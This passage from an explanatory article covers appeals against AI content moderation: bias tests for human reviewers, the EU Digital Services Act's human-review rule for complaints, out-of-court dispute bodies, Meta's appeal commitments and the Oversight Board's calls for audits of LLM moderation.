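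An employer can test its reviewers as well as its software. It could plant 100 wrong verdicts in the review queue, 50 that clear insults to Nigerians and 50 that clear the same insults to Poles. If reviewers reversed 20 of the first group and 35 of the second (invented numbers again), human review would be widening the gap between how the two groups are treated. The employer could also have reviewers record their own verdicts before they see the AI's, to find out whether the AI improves their decisions or makes them worse.

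### What the law requires of appeals

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users of online platforms a right to challenge moderation decisions. Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. They must also give the user a reasoned decision and mention the option of out-of-court dispute settlement, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

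It is less clear whether a person has to read each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the law does not require this. They point out that the Act's preamble refers to human review of complaint-handling *systems*, not complaints. But Article 20 refers to *decisions*, which gives the stricter reading some support.

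Griffin and Stallman also think it would be a mistake to have a person check every complaint. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked moderators would probably approve most of the software's decisions without much thought. They would have experts examine representative samples and use the results to correct the system. They would reserve a real conversation with a person for serious cases, such as losing an account.

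Sampling is the better way to find a pattern like the 6-point gap, which no single complaint can reveal. But it doesn't help a user whose wrongly removed post is not in the sample. A quick human review may not help that user either, even if it makes the process seem fairer, as Chen and colleagues' follow-up study suggests it does.

Users who lose an internal appeal can go to one of eleven certified dispute settlement bodies. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that these bodies are currently free to the user and that the platform pays their fees regardless of who wins. They worry that this rewards the bodies for the number of cases they handle, not the quality of their decisions. A body's decision is therefore not guaranteed to be better than the platform's, so these bodies need testing too.

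Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to make appeals usable. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced binding commitments that Meta must carry out within four months. Facebook and Instagram users who appeal against the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A user who quoted an insult to condemn it could then supply the missing context. Whether this makes verdicts fairer depends on how often a good explanation changes the result. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and says that problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain.

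The Act's appeal rules cover only platforms' decisions about their users' posts and accounts, so they give neither employee a right to appeal over a message in a company chat. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but this does not let anyone appeal against a chatbot's opinion about a quarrel. For an employer, the EU's data protection law may matter more, since it has its own requirements for human involvement in automated decisions.

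### Outside audits and the Oversight Board

An outside auditor can run tests that users and employees cannot. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of experts that makes binding decisions on individual posts and recommends policies, is one candidate. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it was moving to more advanced AI moderation, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They called for regular audits of how the systems perform in practice and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

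In June the Oversight Board issued its first ruling on account bans and recommended a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). In July the Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which assesses how well LLMs protect free expression.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 1, 2026) invites comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The resulting report is meant to guide the whole industry.

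Binding decisions on single posts are a limited remedy. Griffin and Stallman cite a study of the Board as evidence that such reviews leave a lot of room to tailor their reasoning and outcome in ways that limit their impact. An audit of the whole system could do more. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system, so it may be able to run tests that outsiders cannot. However, other researchers can check its conclusions only if it publishes the methods and error rates behind them.
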